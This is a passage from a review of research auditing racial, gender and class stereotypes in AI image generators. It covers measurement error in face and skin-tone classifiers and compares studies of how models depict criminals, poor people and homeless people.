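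DeepFace's weaker scores matter because Balestri relied on it, as did Gupta and Brown. Gupta and Brown argue that no plausible error could turn an even split into their overall figure of 76.4% men, and they are probably right. Their more surprising finding, that men made up 57.6% of the images for historically female occupations, is less secure. DeepFace got gender wrong for 7.3% of the faces in the first test. If half of those faces were women and every error was a woman read as a man, it misread 14.6% of the women. The same error rate would turn an even split into 57.3% men. Some individual results are much more secure, such as the finding that 80–92% of cleaners were men.

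The race categories are another weak point. In the DeepFace test, the program put 7.5% of the faces into categories that no prompt had asked for, such as Latino and Middle Eastern. The Latino and Middle Eastern figures that Balestri counted among Gemini's images, 4% in total, could therefore all be errors. Luo and colleagues leave out Latino people because they don't think anyone can identify them by sight without relying on stereotypes. Wei and colleagues merge Indian, Latino and Middle Eastern faces into "Others". Both choices make the remaining labels more reliable. But auditors using those categories couldn't detect a skew towards Middle Eastern or Latino figures, which is the most important one to check for with the prompts "a terrorist" and "an illegal person".

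Naik and Nushi compared human and automated labels across occupations and found correlations of at least 0.99 for gender and between 0.87 and 0.99 for White and Black figures. Other racial groups, children and people over 60 appeared too rarely to test. A high correlation doesn't rule out a constant error, because if a program overstated the share of men by ten percentage points in every occupation, its labels would still correlate perfectly with the human ones.

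### Language models as judges

A vision-language model can use the whole picture to answer questions that a face classifier can't, such as whether a person seems poor. Dai and colleagues asked two of them, Qwen3-VL and GPT-5.4, whether each image showed one attribute, its opposite, or neither, without revealing which attribute was the stereotype. The models gave the same answer for 77% of the images and opposite answers for only 0.8%. In most disagreements, Qwen3-VL chose an attribute and GPT-5.4 answered "neither". The headline result therefore depended heavily on which model was used. Qwen3-VL found the stereotype in 52.5% of the images from neutral prompts, while GPT-5.4 found it in 37.0% of the same images.

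The researchers also compared automated ratings with those of their twelve volunteers. Ratings from two AI models, Qwen3-VL and Gemma-4, had correlations of 0.76 and 0.78 with the volunteers' average. Pairs of volunteers correlated at only 0.65, but an average of twelve ratings is easier to match than one person's ratings because it contains much less noise. If pairs correlate at 0.65, a typical volunteer should correlate at about 0.79 with the average of the other eleven, so the models were about as good as one ordinary volunteer.

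Qwen3-VL and Gemma-4 also agreed with people more closely on some subjects than others. The correlation was 0.84 for race, gender, profession and age, but for the remaining categories it was 0.51 for Qwen3-VL and 0.60 for Gemma-4. One image showed a woman in a home office with hunting trophies on the wall, as the prompt had asked. The volunteers gave it 0.42 out of 5 for matching a male stereotype, while both programs gave it 4, apparently because of the trophies. A program that judges images this way might label a hooded figure as a man because of the hood, and the audit would then attribute the program's stereotype to the image model.

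Wealth is especially hard to judge. Dai and colleagues used pairs of prompts that explicitly asked for opposite attributes, such as "poor" and "rich", and checked how often the judge recognised the requested attribute in both images. For gender, both images passed in 53% of cases with Qwen3-VL as the judge and 44% with GPT-5.4. For socioeconomic status, the figures were 12% and 5%. The image model or the judge could be at fault. Either way, finding few "poor" people in a set of images doesn't show that the model avoids the stereotype.

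### Measuring skin tone

Auditors can measure skin tone without sorting anyone into a race. The Monk Skin Tone scale has ten reference colours, from lightest (1) to darkest (10). The older Fitzpatrick scale groups skin into six types by how it reacts to the sun. It was designed mainly for White people, so it distinguishes poorly between darker tones.

A program can't just average the colour of a face, because a pale person at sunset may have the same pixel values as a darker person at noon. Balestri's procedure tries to separate skin from light in four steps:

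1. Correct the lighting. The program evens out the contrast and blends the result half and half with the original. It then takes the brightest pixels outside the face as a stand-in for white, and shifts the colours of the whole picture until those pixels are neutral.
2. Mask the skin. Software places 468 points on the largest face. The program keeps the cheeks, jaw, nose and forehead, and cuts out the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and mouth.
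3. Cluster the pixels. The program sorts the remaining pixels into four groups of similar colour. Starting with the largest group, it adds groups until they cover at least 36% of the skin, then takes their weighted average. If the groups hold 30%, 28%, 27% and 15% of the pixels, it uses the first two. This keeps a shiny nose or a deep shadow from affecting the result much.
4. Match the colour to the scale. The program picks the Monk colour nearest to that average, in a colour space where equal distances look roughly equal to the eye.

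The lighting step depends on the background containing something white. If the brightest area is a wall that looks cream, adding blue to the whole picture is the right correction only when the wall is white and a warm lamp is tinting it. If the paint is cream, the correction makes the face cooler than it was in the generated image. The correction also can't undo the effect of a lamp that lights only the face. Balestri cites experiments in which lighting, camera and background shifted apparent skin tone by more than one Monk step.

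For "a person", his averages were 3.52 for GPT Image 1.5 and 5.14 for Gemini Flash 2.5 Image, a difference of 1.6 steps. On the Fitzpatrick scale, 94% of GPT's figures for that prompt were in the two lightest types, compared with 28% of Gemini's. But the face-analysis software classified nearly all of both models' figures as White, so race labels and skin tone aren't interchangeable.

Balestri suggests that make-up helps explain why women measured darker than men overall, because the women often wore blush or warm-toned contouring on their cheeks, which the mask includes. White balance can't remove blush, because blush isn't in the background. But his averages for GPT fit this explanation poorly. "Someone" produced mostly women and had GPT's lightest average, at 3.42, while "an individual" produced nearly all men and had its darkest, at 3.85. Gemini drew darker skin than GPT and also drew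 most of the women in the study, so pooling the two models would link women with darker skin even if nobody wore make-up. Comparing women only with women, and measuring the forehead separately from the cheeks, would help separate these effects.

### How wrong labels change a count

Suppose careful raters would read 100 of 1,000 figures as women and the other 900 as men. A program that mislabels 10% of the women and 5% of the men would correctly label 90 women and mislabel 45 men as women. It would report that 13.5% of the figures are women instead of 10%, and a third of the figures it labels as women would be men.

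The same program would report 47.5% if the true share were 50%, and 81.5% if it were 90%. Errors like these pull extreme results towards the middle, so they tend to make a skewed model look more balanced than it is. An auditor who knows the error rates can undo the effect:

true share = (reported share − share of men misread) ÷ (1 − share of women misread − share of men misread)

Here that is (13.5 − 5) ÷ 85, or 10%.

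The correction works only if the error rates apply to the prompt under test. A program that is reliable on smiling portraits may do worse on thieves in hoods, and its errors would then account for part of the difference between the two prompts. Wei and colleagues checked for this in their study of emotions by generating faces with a named gender, race and age for each of six emotions. The program recognised at least 97% of the women under every emotion. An audit of crime could run the same check with "a female burglar" and "a male burglar", after confirming by eye that the model had followed the prompts.

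### How chance changes a count

Even if every label is correct, an audit still has sampling error, because a model produces different images each time it is given the same prompt. If 5 of 100 images show Black figures, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 11%, so the model's true rate could plausibly be less than half or more than double the observed 5%. Over many repeated audits, about 95% of intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. With 50 Black figures in 1,000 images, the interval narrows to about 4% to 6.5%.

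A model may sometimes draw people from a group even if none appear in the images tested. Naik and Nushi's crowd workers saw no Black people in 72% of the occupations they tested on the old DALL-E 2. With 50 images per occupation, seeing none in a single occupation is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. Seeing none across that many occupations is much stronger evidence than seeing none in one.

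Gupta and Brown give a margin of error of 9.8 points either way for each occupation and model, and flag the 16 of 80 results within that margin of an even split. They are less careful in measuring how much wording matters. For this they use the spread in the share of men across five phrasings, which averaged between 9.6 and 13.3 points, depending on the model. But each phrasing had only 20 images, so even if the true share of men were 80% for every phrasing, chance alone would produce a spread of about 9 points. Much of the apparent sensitivity to wording could therefore be due to chance.

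Smith and colleagues find a similar problem in studies that compare image quality between groups. Most of these studies treat any gap as a failure and leave uncertainty out of their results, so readers can't tell whether a gap reflects unfairness or noise. More images would reduce the noise but wouldn't correct wrong labels. With a million images, the program in the example above would still report 13.5% women, with a very narrow interval around that wrong figure.

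### When there is no clear face

Many audits drop images in which the software can't find a face. Wei and colleagues replaced each one with a new image until they had 1,000 usable faces per prompt and model. This made little difference for neutral portraits, where they discarded 0.5% of the images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 1.8% of those from Wan2.1, a Chinese model. For "a fearful person", they discarded 20.7% and 29.1%, because the models often drew people covering their faces with their hands. The final sample for fear therefore left out frightened people who were hiding their faces.

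Filtering out images without a visible face would probably affect pictures of people sleeping in the street more. Suppose a model makes 100 images of "a homeless person", 80 of men and 20 of women. Half of the men and two of the women are asleep with their faces under a blanket. The filter leaves 40 men and 18 women, so the audit reports 69% men instead of 80%. The filter also removes most of the sleeping figures, whose posture and surroundings would show whether the depiction is degrading.

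Forcing a label onto every image doesn't solve this. Gupta and Brown set DeepFace to return a gender even when it found no face, and the occupations they studied included surgeons and firefighters, who often wear masks or helmets.

Pictures of groups are harder to label. Balestri's program labels only the largest face, which is sensible for a portrait, but in a family photo it would record only whoever sits nearest the camera. Auditors could instead keep only the pictures in which the software finds every face, but this would make the model's families look smaller than they are, because pictures of larger families would be dropped more often. If the software finds each face 95% of the time, independently of the others, it finds both people in 90% of pictures of couples, but all six people in only 74% of pictures of a family of six.

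Auditors can reduce the problem by prompting for images in which race and skin tone are easier to classify, as *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) does by controlling the image style. This suits a study of faces, but a clear portrait of a homeless person would leave out most of the street around them.

It's safer to keep every image, allow "can't tell" as an answer, and report how often that answer occurs for each prompt. In the example of the sleeping figures, an auditor would report 40 men, 18 women and 42 unreadable figures. The share of men must then lie between 40%, if all the unreadable figures are women, and 82%, if they are all men. That range is wide, but it contains the true figure of 80%, while filtering out the unreadable figures gives 69%.

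## How do image models portray criminals?

The first audits of crime prompts tested early versions of Stable Diffusion, so their findings are now dated. In 2022, Bianchi and colleagues generated images from ten descriptors, including several crime words. For "a thug" and "a person stealing", Stable Diffusion produced faces with dark skin and stereotypically Black features. For "a terrorist", it produced brown-skinned men with dark hair and beards, and for "an illegal person", brown faces.

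"A person stealing" is the most informative of the four prompts, because it names only an act and doesn't have the history of coded use that "thug" and "illegal" have.

This evidence is limited because the researchers didn't count how many images fit the stereotype. They published ten random images out of each 100 and described what they saw, so readers can't tell whether 70 or all 100 of the thieves looked Black. They chose this approach because they thought striking examples would alert people to the problem better than statistics alone.

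The researchers also tried to remove the stereotype by changing the prompt. When they asked for "a white terrorist", many of the men still had long beards, and the researchers concluded that the model couldn't separate terrorism from Middle Eastern identity. That conclusion is too strong, since plenty of White men have long beards. They got better evidence when they added "from diverse cultures" to the terrorist prompt and made 100 more images, which still showed features associated with Middle Eastern people. They suspect that the model treats "diverse" as "different from White Americans". If so, adding the phrase would make this stereotype worse.

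For a 2023 Bloomberg investigation, Leonardo Nicoletti and Dina Bass had Stable Diffusion generate 300 faces for each of 14 jobs and three crime words, "inmate", "drug dealer" and "terrorist", then measured skin colour from the pixels of each face. More than 80% of the generated inmates had darker skin, and the reporters concluded that the model overrepresented darker-skinned people among criminals generally. Skin colour alone doesn't distinguish Black inmates from Latino or South Asian ones, though.

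### Ten thousand criminals

In *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024) generated 10,000 images for each prompt word with Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), a larger version of Stable Diffusion released in 2023. They then used a classifier they had built to label the perceived race of the faces. It labelled most of the figures for "criminal" as Black. For "terrorist", the most common label was Middle Eastern, and none of the 10,000 figures was labelled White.

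Both crime words moved SDXL's results a long way from its default. When the prompt was just "a photo of a person", 47% of the figures were White, 33% were Black, and only about 12% were Middle Eastern or Latino.

The classifier found no White people in 10,000 images of terrorists, so the true rate is probably below 0.03%. Classifier error is unlikely to explain this result. The classifier was right 88% of the time on SDXL images whose prompts named a race. It could easily have labeled some bearded Indian or Latino men as Middle Eastern, but it is much less likely to have missed White men altogether. White people appeared in the images for all 32 jobs in the same study, including 3% of the sushi chefs.

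The result for "criminal" is less clear-cut because SDXL also produced Black majorities for several lawful jobs. Black people made up 88% of its security guards, 57% of its soldiers, 54% of its cleaners and 52% of its musicians, so the model doesn't simply equate being Black with breaking the law. It may associate Black people with physical force or low pay, and "criminal" may share some of those associations, though neither explanation fits musicians very well. Whatever the cause, SDXL's images of criminals usually match an old and damaging stereotype of Black people.

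Training data show a similar pattern. As the first section described, in one collection of web images, Black people, and especially Middle Eastern people, appear more often in images with crime words in their captions than in the collection as a whole. That collection is different from and smaller than the one used to train SDXL, so the match is only suggestive.

### One portrait from a thousand

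In *GLEaN*, Ding, Bent and Wendell (2026) tested the same model by merging many of its images into one portrait per prompt. They wanted to show people without statistical training what kind of person a model depicts, and they also tested the portraits on viewers. Their 40 short prompts named jobs and social roles, from "a judge" to "a refugee". Six were criminal labels: "a convict", "a drug dealer", "a felon", "a gang member", "an inmate" and "a prisoner".

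The method has four steps:

1. Generate more than 1,000 images for a prompt.
2. Find the face in each image and throw out any image with no detectable face, a face turned to the side or a strongly tilted head.
3. Rotate, resize and shift the remaining images so that the eyes are always in the same place.
4. At each pixel position, sort the colour values from all the images and keep the middle one, the median.

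The researchers then used software to estimate the skin tone, gender and emotion of each finished portrait. All six criminal portraits came out as men. The supplementary tables of *GLEaN* give a Monk score for every portrait, with higher scores for darker skin. Averaging them within the study's five groups gives this:

| Group | Portraits | Average Monk score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-collar, such as "a lawyer" | 17 | 5.9 | 5–7 |
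| Blue-collar, such as "a janitor" | 6 | 6.5 | 6–8 |
| Benevolent, such as "a volunteer" | 5 | 6.6 | 5–8 |
| Marginalised, such as "a refugee" | 6 | 7.8 | 7–9 |
| Criminal | 6 | 8.2 | 8–9 |

Every criminal portrait had darker skin than every white-collar one. "Convict" scored 9 and the other five criminal portraits scored 8, while no white-collar portrait scored above 7. The criminal scores overlap with those of the other three groups; "activist" and "street vendor", for example, also scored 8. Ding and colleagues report that group membership explains 59% of the variance in skin tone, and the published scores yield the same figure. It covers all five groups, so it doesn't measure how strongly SDXL links crime with dark skin.

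Skin in the marginalised portraits was nearly as dark as in the criminal ones. SDXL seems to give darker skin to people whom society looks down on, whether or not they have committed a crime. Low pay alone doesn't explain this, since skin in the blue-collar portraits was only slightly darker than in the white-collar ones.

The 59% figure has several limitations. The researchers chose both the prompts and the groups, and 40 portraits is a small sample. "Convict", "inmate" and "prisoner" describe mostly the same people, so the six criminal labels aren't six separate tests. All six evoke prison, drugs or gangs, and none refers to fraud, bribery or tax evasion, so "criminal" here mostly means the stereotypical kind.

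### Do darker faces look angrier?

Among the 40 portraits, those with darker skin also scored higher for anger. A program estimated how likely it was that each merged face showed each emotion. An anger score of 80% is therefore the estimated likelihood that the merged face looked angry, not the share of original images that showed angry people.

Five of the six criminal portraits scored higher for anger than any of the other 34 portraits. "Prisoner" scored 90.6%, "felon" 79.9% and "drug dealer" 67.4%. Outside the criminal group, the highest score was 49.1%, for "deportee".

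The sixth criminal portrait, "convict", shows how unreliable these numbers are. It tied for the darkest skin of all 40, yet scored only 14.2% for anger, 76 points below "prisoner". The two words mean nearly the same thing, so the gap probably comes more from the emotion software, or from small details of the two merged faces, than from any real difference in how SDXL treats the words.

Ding and colleagues read the correlation as evidence that SDXL encodes stereotypes about emotion as well as appearance. They may be right, but the crime words in the prompts might produce dark skin and scowls independently, since a prisoner has reason to look unhappy whatever his skin tone. The software might also mislabel darker faces as angry more often, and the researchers acknowledge that their tools may have biases. Comparing "a White prisoner" with "a Black prisoner" would help, because the crime would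 stay the same while the skin tone changed, but someone would still have to check the emotion labels by eye.

### What a merged portrait leaves out

A merged portrait shows the middle value of a set of images at each pixel, but not how much the images vary. If 60 out of 100 felons have dark skin and 40 have light skin, the middle value at a pixel on the cheek falls among the 60 darker faces, so the portrait shows a dark-skinned man and no trace of the other 40. If all 100 had dark skin, the portrait would look much the same, perhaps slightly darker. Ding and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and that their method also removes the setting, the objects and the position of the body. The filter might also reject an image of a handcuffed man staring at the floor.

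AlDahoul and colleagues' counts are a useful complement to the median portrait because both come from SDXL. Most of the criminals SDXL generated were Black, but a median portrait cannot show the ones who were not.

The two studies disagree on some jobs. AlDahoul and colleagues classified 88% of security guards and 53% of janitors as Black, but *GLEaN*'s portraits of both jobs scored 6, the same as the lawyer and the judge. AlDahoul and colleagues used prompts with details such as "closeup headshot facing forward", while *GLEaN* used bare phrases such as "an architect". If that difference was enough to change who appeared, SDXL's results for jobs are very sensitive to wording.

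The skin-tone scores may also overstate how dark the skin is. None of the 40 portraits scored below 5, not even those for "doctor" and "pharmacist", jobs for which AlDahoul and colleagues found that over 60% of SDXL's figures were White. The scores are safer to read as a ranking from lighter to darker than as measurements of actual skin tone. The finding holds up on that reading, because the criminal portraits still rank at or near the dark end.

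*GLEaN* came out in 2026 but describes SDXL, a model from 2023. SDXL is free to download and its weights don't change, so the findings apply to anyone who still uses it, but they are poor evidence about current models.

### White criminals in DALL-E 3

In one study, DALL-E 3, a 2023 model from OpenAI, mostly portrayed criminals as White men. For *Unveiling Bias*, Cordero, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used the model to make 100 images for each of 28 prompts, including "Show me a picture of a criminal". One researcher labelled the gender and race of every figure. Of the criminals, 68.4% were labelled White, 14.3% Asian, 5.1% Black, 5.1% Latino and the rest "other", and 93.9% were labelled as men.

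The researchers also asked for people with good and bad traits, using prompts of the form "Show me a corrupt person".

| Word tested | White | Men |
|---|---|---|
| "corrupt" | 93.3% | 100% |
| "unethical" | 92.3% | 94.8% |
| "dishonest" | 73.9% | 92.6% |
| "criminal" | 68.4% | 93.9% |
| "friendly" | 55.6% | 47.5% |
| "affectionate" | 49.0% | 27.8% |
| "doctor" | 27.3% | 47.5% |
| All 28 prompts | 47% | 48.4% |

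Cordero and colleagues suspect that OpenAI built in guardrails to keep DALL-E 3 from showing Black people as criminals. Their figures only partly support this. The share of Black criminals was low, but DALL-E 3 rarely showed Black people at all. They made up 7% of the whole set, 6.1% of the doctors and 5.1% of the friendly people. Guardrails against showing Black people as criminals would not explain why so few of the friendly people were Black.

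The high share of White people is more distinctive. "Criminal" produced a higher share of White people than any of the other nine words in its group, all ordinary occupations except "activist". The next highest was "waiter", at 57.6%. White men also dominated the images for dishonesty and corruption, so DALL-E 3 portrayed bad conduct differently from most other subjects.

Some of this may come from familiar characters. The images for "dishonest" included a Pinocchio figure, which is weak evidence of a stereotype about White people. Those for "unethical" included a mobster, who could himself be a stereotype, since American films have so often made mobsters Italian. Many people already picture a "corrupt" person as a White man in a suit taking a bribe, so that result is also a stereotype by the definition used here, even if it targets a group with much more power. It is debatable whether it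 is as objectionable as a set of images of Black thieves, but a model that replaces one with the other is still stereotyping.

The study has serious limits. It relied on a single labeller, which is a particular weakness for deciding who is Latino or Middle Eastern. The published tables also contain errors. Maids and mechanics have identical figures for every race and for gender, with women making up 88.9% of both. Two prompts are very unlikely to match so exactly, so one set of figures probably overwrote the other. The racial shares for construction workers add up to less than 92%.

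The percentages for "criminal" add up to 100% and don't duplicate another row. They imply about 98 labelled images, five of which showed Black people. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 11%, still far below the rate in SDXL, where most of the criminals were Black. The researchers released their images, so a second person could relabel the criminals in an afternoon, which would resolve most of the doubt about the labels.

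They also compared their images with real figures, using arrest data for race and federal prison data for gender. People who are arrested and people in federal prison are different populations, and it is hard to say which is the right comparison for "a criminal".

### Why would two models disagree so much?

The most obvious explanations for the difference between the two studies are weak. AlDahoul and colleagues and Cordero and colleagues both tested the word "criminal", so the choice of crime word can't account for it. The age of the models can't either, since SDXL and DALL-E 3 both came out in 2023. Labelling errors would have to be enormous to turn a Black majority into five Black faces out of 98.

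That leaves the models themselves, the software around them and the rest of the prompt's wording.

Different models can give different results for the same prompt. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* tested three models with identical prompts about jobs, places and surnames, generating 100 images per prompt. Google's Imagen 4 Fast overrepresented White people more than the other two and gave lighter, more uniform skin tones. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo was the furthest from census figures overall, yet had the widest range of skin tones. None of the prompts concerned crime, so the study shows only that models differ in their general racial balance. A model that strongly defaults to White people will tend to produce White criminals even if nobody has tuned it to do so.

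The software around a model can also change the images it produces without changing what the model has learned. AlDahoul and colleagues trained 12 small add-ons for SDXL, one for each combination of six races and two genders, and had the system pick one at random for each image. Although they trained the add-ons only on pictures of people at work, the racial distribution also became much more even for attributes such as "criminal" and "terrorist". A user of that version would see a varied group of criminals, but the base model would still have the original association.

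DALL-E 3 is a commercial service that rewrites prompts before it makes an image, which could have added or removed a description of the criminal's race. OpenAI was already adding protections to DALL-E 2 in 2022, when Bianchi and colleagues noticed that its images of people at work had a range of skin tones. SDXL has no such layer of protections or prompt rewriting when a researcher runs it on their own computer.

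Wording could still matter in two ways. The sentence around the word "criminal" may shift the results, as the findings on security guards suggest. The two models were also tested on different kinds of wrongdoing. The SDXL portraits covered gang members and prisoners, while the DALL-E 3 study covered corrupt and unethical people. It's quite possible that SDXL would also show a White man for "a corrupt person", and that DALL-E 3 would show darker faces for "a gang member".

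Test results for commercial services can also depend on the date of the test, because a company can change its filters at any time. Anyone who downloads SDXL today, by contrast, gets the same model as in 2023.

An experiment could separate most of these causes:

| Question | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Is it the general default? | Add "a person" as a control in both systems | The racial balance is about the same for "a person" and "a criminal" |
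| Is it the rewriting? | Give SDXL both the original prompt and the commercial system's rewritten version | SDXL shows mostly White criminals only for the rewritten version |
| Is it the kind of crime? | Use "gang member", "burglar", "embezzler" and "corrupt official" in the same sentence | The balance changes with the crime in both systems |
| Is it the date? | Repeat the test every month | The commercial results change while SDXL's stay the same |

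The rewriting test is practical because OpenAI and Google have let programmers see the rewritten prompts. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues used this approach in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) to study how rewriting affects images of different countries. If SDXL still showed mostly Black criminals when given the rewritten prompt, the cause would have to be in the commercial image model or in a filter that acts later.

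### Crime prompts on newer systems

Newer commercial systems mostly don't refuse to draw criminals. Urman and colleagues tested DALL-E 3 in January 2025, and Imagen 4 and GPT Image 1.5 in spring 2026. Their 280 basic prompts included 20 about policing and crime. Each prompt also had 31 versions that named a country or region, usually in a local language. When a system refused a prompt, they tried it up to five more times.

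Imagen 4 produced an image for all 8,960 prompts. GPT Image 1.5 never produced one for 105 of them, and DALL-E 3 for 152. Those two systems mainly blocked political prompts about non-Western or authoritarian countries. Even if all the refusals had been for prompts about policing or crime, GPT Image 1.5 would still have produced images for about 84% of the prompts on those topics, and DALL-E 3 for about 76%.

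Refusal rates also vary between the latest models. Dai and colleagues tested neutral scenes that weren't specifically about crime. GPT Image 2 returned 99.7% of the images, while Nano Banana 2 left out about a fifth. An audit of "a criminal" on these two models might therefore compare a nearly complete set of images with one that has many missing.

*Physiognomy Revisited* (Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh, 2026) came closer to testing how newer models portray criminals, though it used edits of existing faces instead of new faces generated from a neutral prompt. Physiognomy is the old idea that a face reveals a person's character. In the nineteenth century, the Italian criminologist Cesare Lombroso claimed that criminals had recognisable features, a theory scientists have long discarded.

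In one study, researchers gave AI-generated faces to two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and GPT Image 1 Mini. They asked each model to make the person look Hispanic, Black, White or Asian, and also to look like someone with or without a criminal record. A criminal record doesn't show on anyone's face, so a model could reasonably refuse or make the two versions look no different.

At first, the models often made the difference obvious by adding mugshot backgrounds and police placards. The researchers then told the models not to add text, signs or mugshot framing. They also tried a second wording, which asked for a thriller character who turns out either to be innocent or to have a criminal record. The models complied with over 97% of the requests in these two forms.

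To test whether the edited faces still differed, the researchers trained a classifier to tell the two versions apart. If the two sets looked the same, it would be right about 50% of the time. It was right 86–87% of the time for GPT Image 1 Mini and 71–77% for Gemini, depending on the wording. These figures are uncertain by about 10 points either way, but the classifier did no better than chance when the researchers split images of the same kind into two groups. For Qwen, an open model, it was right only 54–61% of the time, so Qwen's "criminals" looked much more like everyone else.

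The requests named the same four races with and without a criminal record, so a difference in racial balance can't explain the result. The images must have differed in some other way, perhaps in expression, clothes, lighting or skin tone within a race. The study didn't identify which of these mattered for criminality, but it shows that a model can have a visual stereotype of criminals even when the user chooses the race. Counting Black and White faces wouldn't detect this stereotype.

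The refusals were also uneven. With the first wording, GPT Image 1 Mini refused 79.3% of requests to make someone look Black with a criminal record, compared with 17.3% of requests to make someone look Black without one. It also refused more requests that mentioned a criminal record for the other three groups, but the gap was largest for Black people. Refusals nearly disappeared when the request included instructions not to add a mugshot.

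A filter of this kind can also distort an audit. Suppose a system rewrites the prompt "a criminal" as 50 requests for a Black criminal and 50 for a White one, then refuses 80% of the first group and 20% of the second. The auditor would receive ten images of Black criminals and 40 of White ones, and might conclude that the model tends to portray criminals as White. Counting the refusals wouldn't reveal the cause, because the auditor would see only 50 refusals of the same neutral prompt.

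None of these three studies of newer systems reports who appears when a user asks only for "a criminal". Editing raises a more immediate worry about suspect sketches, the use Wan and colleagues warned about. If an officer mentioned a suspect's criminal record in an editing prompt, the tool could change the face in ways no witness had described.

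## How do image models portray poverty and homelessness?

In 2022, Bianchi and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion ten descriptors, including "a poor person". The faces it generated for that prompt had dark skin and stereotypically Black features, much like those for "a thug". When they asked for "a white poor person", most of the faces still had dark skin, though some now had features such as blue eyes. This is better evidence of stereotyping than the beards on their "white terrorists", because dark skin contradicts the prompt.

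Two other studies of early models reached different results. In *A Friendly Face* (2023), "poor" was the main adjective that led Stable Diffusion to produce darker-skinned men. *Hidden Bias in the Machine* reports no significant racial difference between positive adjectives, such as "successful", and negative ones, such as "ignorant" and "poor". White people made up about 80% of the Stable Diffusion 1.5 images for both groups of adjectives. But those figures pool all the negative adjectives, so they could easily mask a strong effect of "poor". The negative adjectives did raise the share of men from 37% to about 90%, and the share of overweight people from 7% to 29%.

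### Ninety-three kinds of stigma

Wilson, Ghosh and Caliskan (2025), in *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion's Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones*, tested 93 stigmatised identities, meaning traits for which a society devalues people. The list, which ranges from psoriasis to atheism, comes from earlier research on stigma and health. For each identity, they made 50 images with each of Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and XL (SDXL). Every prompt asked for a front-facing photo with a neutral background and daylight. They also made a control set for "a person" with no stigma. Software found the skin in each image and measured its lightness, from 0 (black) to 100 (white), and how red or yellow it was.

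The study's main finding is that SDXL gave stigmatised people skin that was 13.53% darker and 23.76% less red than version 1.5 did. Average skin lightness fell from 66.5 in version 1.5 to 57.5 in SDXL, and most of that drop came with version 2.1, which averaged 59.6.

Wilson and colleagues conclude that newer versions link stigma more strongly with darker skin. The headline figures only weakly support this, because the control images darkened almost as much, by 12.8%. On average, stigmatised people's skin was 0.2 points darker than the control in version 1.5, 1.3 points lighter in version 2.1 and 0.9 points darker in SDXL.

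The change in redness has the same problem. The researchers measured redness because other work suggests that people with yellower skin face more discrimination. But the stigmatised people were redder than the controls in all three versions, and the control images also became less red in SDXL.

The averages do hide one very large effect, and it concerns poverty.

| Prompts | Lightness, 1.5 | Lightness, 2.1 | Lightness, SDXL |
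|---|---|---|---|
| No stigma | 66.8 | 58.1 | 58.3 |
| All stigmatised identities | 66.6 | 59.5 | 57.4 |
| Less than a high school education | 70.3 | 60.2 | 63.3 |
| Professions, such as manual or service work | 67.5 | 56.0 | 59.6 |
| "Other", including homelessness and a criminal record | 64.2 | 57.2 | 55.1 |
| Ethnic groups | 62.2 | 54.8 | 48.9 |
| "Working class or poor" | 61.2 | 52.9 | 38.1 |

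People described as "working class or poor" were 5 to 6 points darker than the control in the two older versions and 20 points darker in SDXL. SDXL's images of Black or African American people averaged 32.7, and its "working class or poor" people were much closer to that average than to the control. With 50 images per prompt, a gap of 20 points is very unlikely to be due to chance.

This pattern didn't hold for every sign of low status in SDXL's images. People with little schooling came out lighter than the control, and people in manual or service work came out about the same.

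A dirty face or gloomy lighting would also lower the lightness score, and an image model may well add either to a picture of a poor person. Asking for daylight makes gloomy lighting less likely but doesn't rule it out. If grime from manual labour were the main cause of the low scores, images of manual workers should have been dark too, but the average for professions is probably too high for that. Ding and colleagues also linked "welfare recipient" and "homeless person" with darker skin in SDXL, using their merged portraits. The association between poverty and dark skin in SDXL therefore seems real, though 20 points may overstate it.

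"Working class or poor" also combines two different groups, since many working-class people aren't poor. The study can't show which half of the phrase had the effect.

Three more of the 93 identities concern housing: being homeless, living in a trailer park and living in public housing. Five concern crime: having a criminal record, being on parole, drug dealing, belonging to a gang and being a sex offender. None of these has a separate result, because the study averages them all into a group of 20 called "Other", which also contains divorce, polyamory and past abortions. In SDXL that group was 3 points darker than the control, but any of the other 19 identities could have produced the difference, so the result is almost no evidence about homelessness.

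### What else is in a picture of a homeless person?

There is very little evidence about how image models portray poverty and homelessness. Ding and colleagues' merged portrait of a homeless person showed a man, as did all their portraits of marginalised people except "an orphan". No published audit seems to have counted how often generated images of homeless people show someone who is old, bearded or dirty, looks miserable, or is on the street.

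The two studies that included homelessness could show little about where models place homeless people. Wilson and colleagues asked for a neutral background, which rules out a pavement, a shelter or a car, and Ding and colleagues' merged portraits also leave out the setting. Both choices make sense for measuring skin tone. But if a model shows every homeless person asleep in a doorway, it leaves out families in temporary housing and people staying on a friend's sofa, even if the skin tones are evenly mixed.

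The closest substitute is *Pixels of Prejudice* (Elhosary, 2025), which used DALL-E 3 in August 2024 to make 1,200 images, four for each of 300 prompts on seven news topics. Forty-six of the prompts were about poverty. Elhosary started with a neutral prompt and changed it whenever the images looked stereotyped.

| Prompt | What the images showed |
|---|---|
| "poor person" | Distressed Black men |
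| "poor Western person" | People who still looked distressed |
| "poor resilient Western person" | Only men |
| "poor woman" | Distressed Black women |
| "poor Western happy woman" | Women with exaggerated happiness |
| "poor Western resilient woman" | More balanced images |

All four of DALL-E 3's pictures of a "poor person" showed Black people, who made up only about 10% of the figures in Elhosary's images when the prompt didn't specify race. If the four pictures were independent, the chance of this happening at that rate would be one in 10,000. But Elhosary notes that the four images for a prompt usually looked almost the same, so they're closer to a single draw, which would show a Black person one time in ten. Hidden prompt rewriting could have made them so alike, if the system added the same description each time. Elhosary also reads the images more broadly as linking poverty with Black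 people and unemployment with White people. She bases this on more pictures but doesn't give counts.

Her images also show that mood and race can change together. A prompt for a poor family in a food line first produced dark-skinned people in tattered clothes and a dull setting. When she added "hopeful", the family became well groomed and lighter-skinned, with blue eyes, though the word doesn't imply a skin tone. An auditor who only counted races for the original prompt, or only checked whether the images looked respectful, would miss this.

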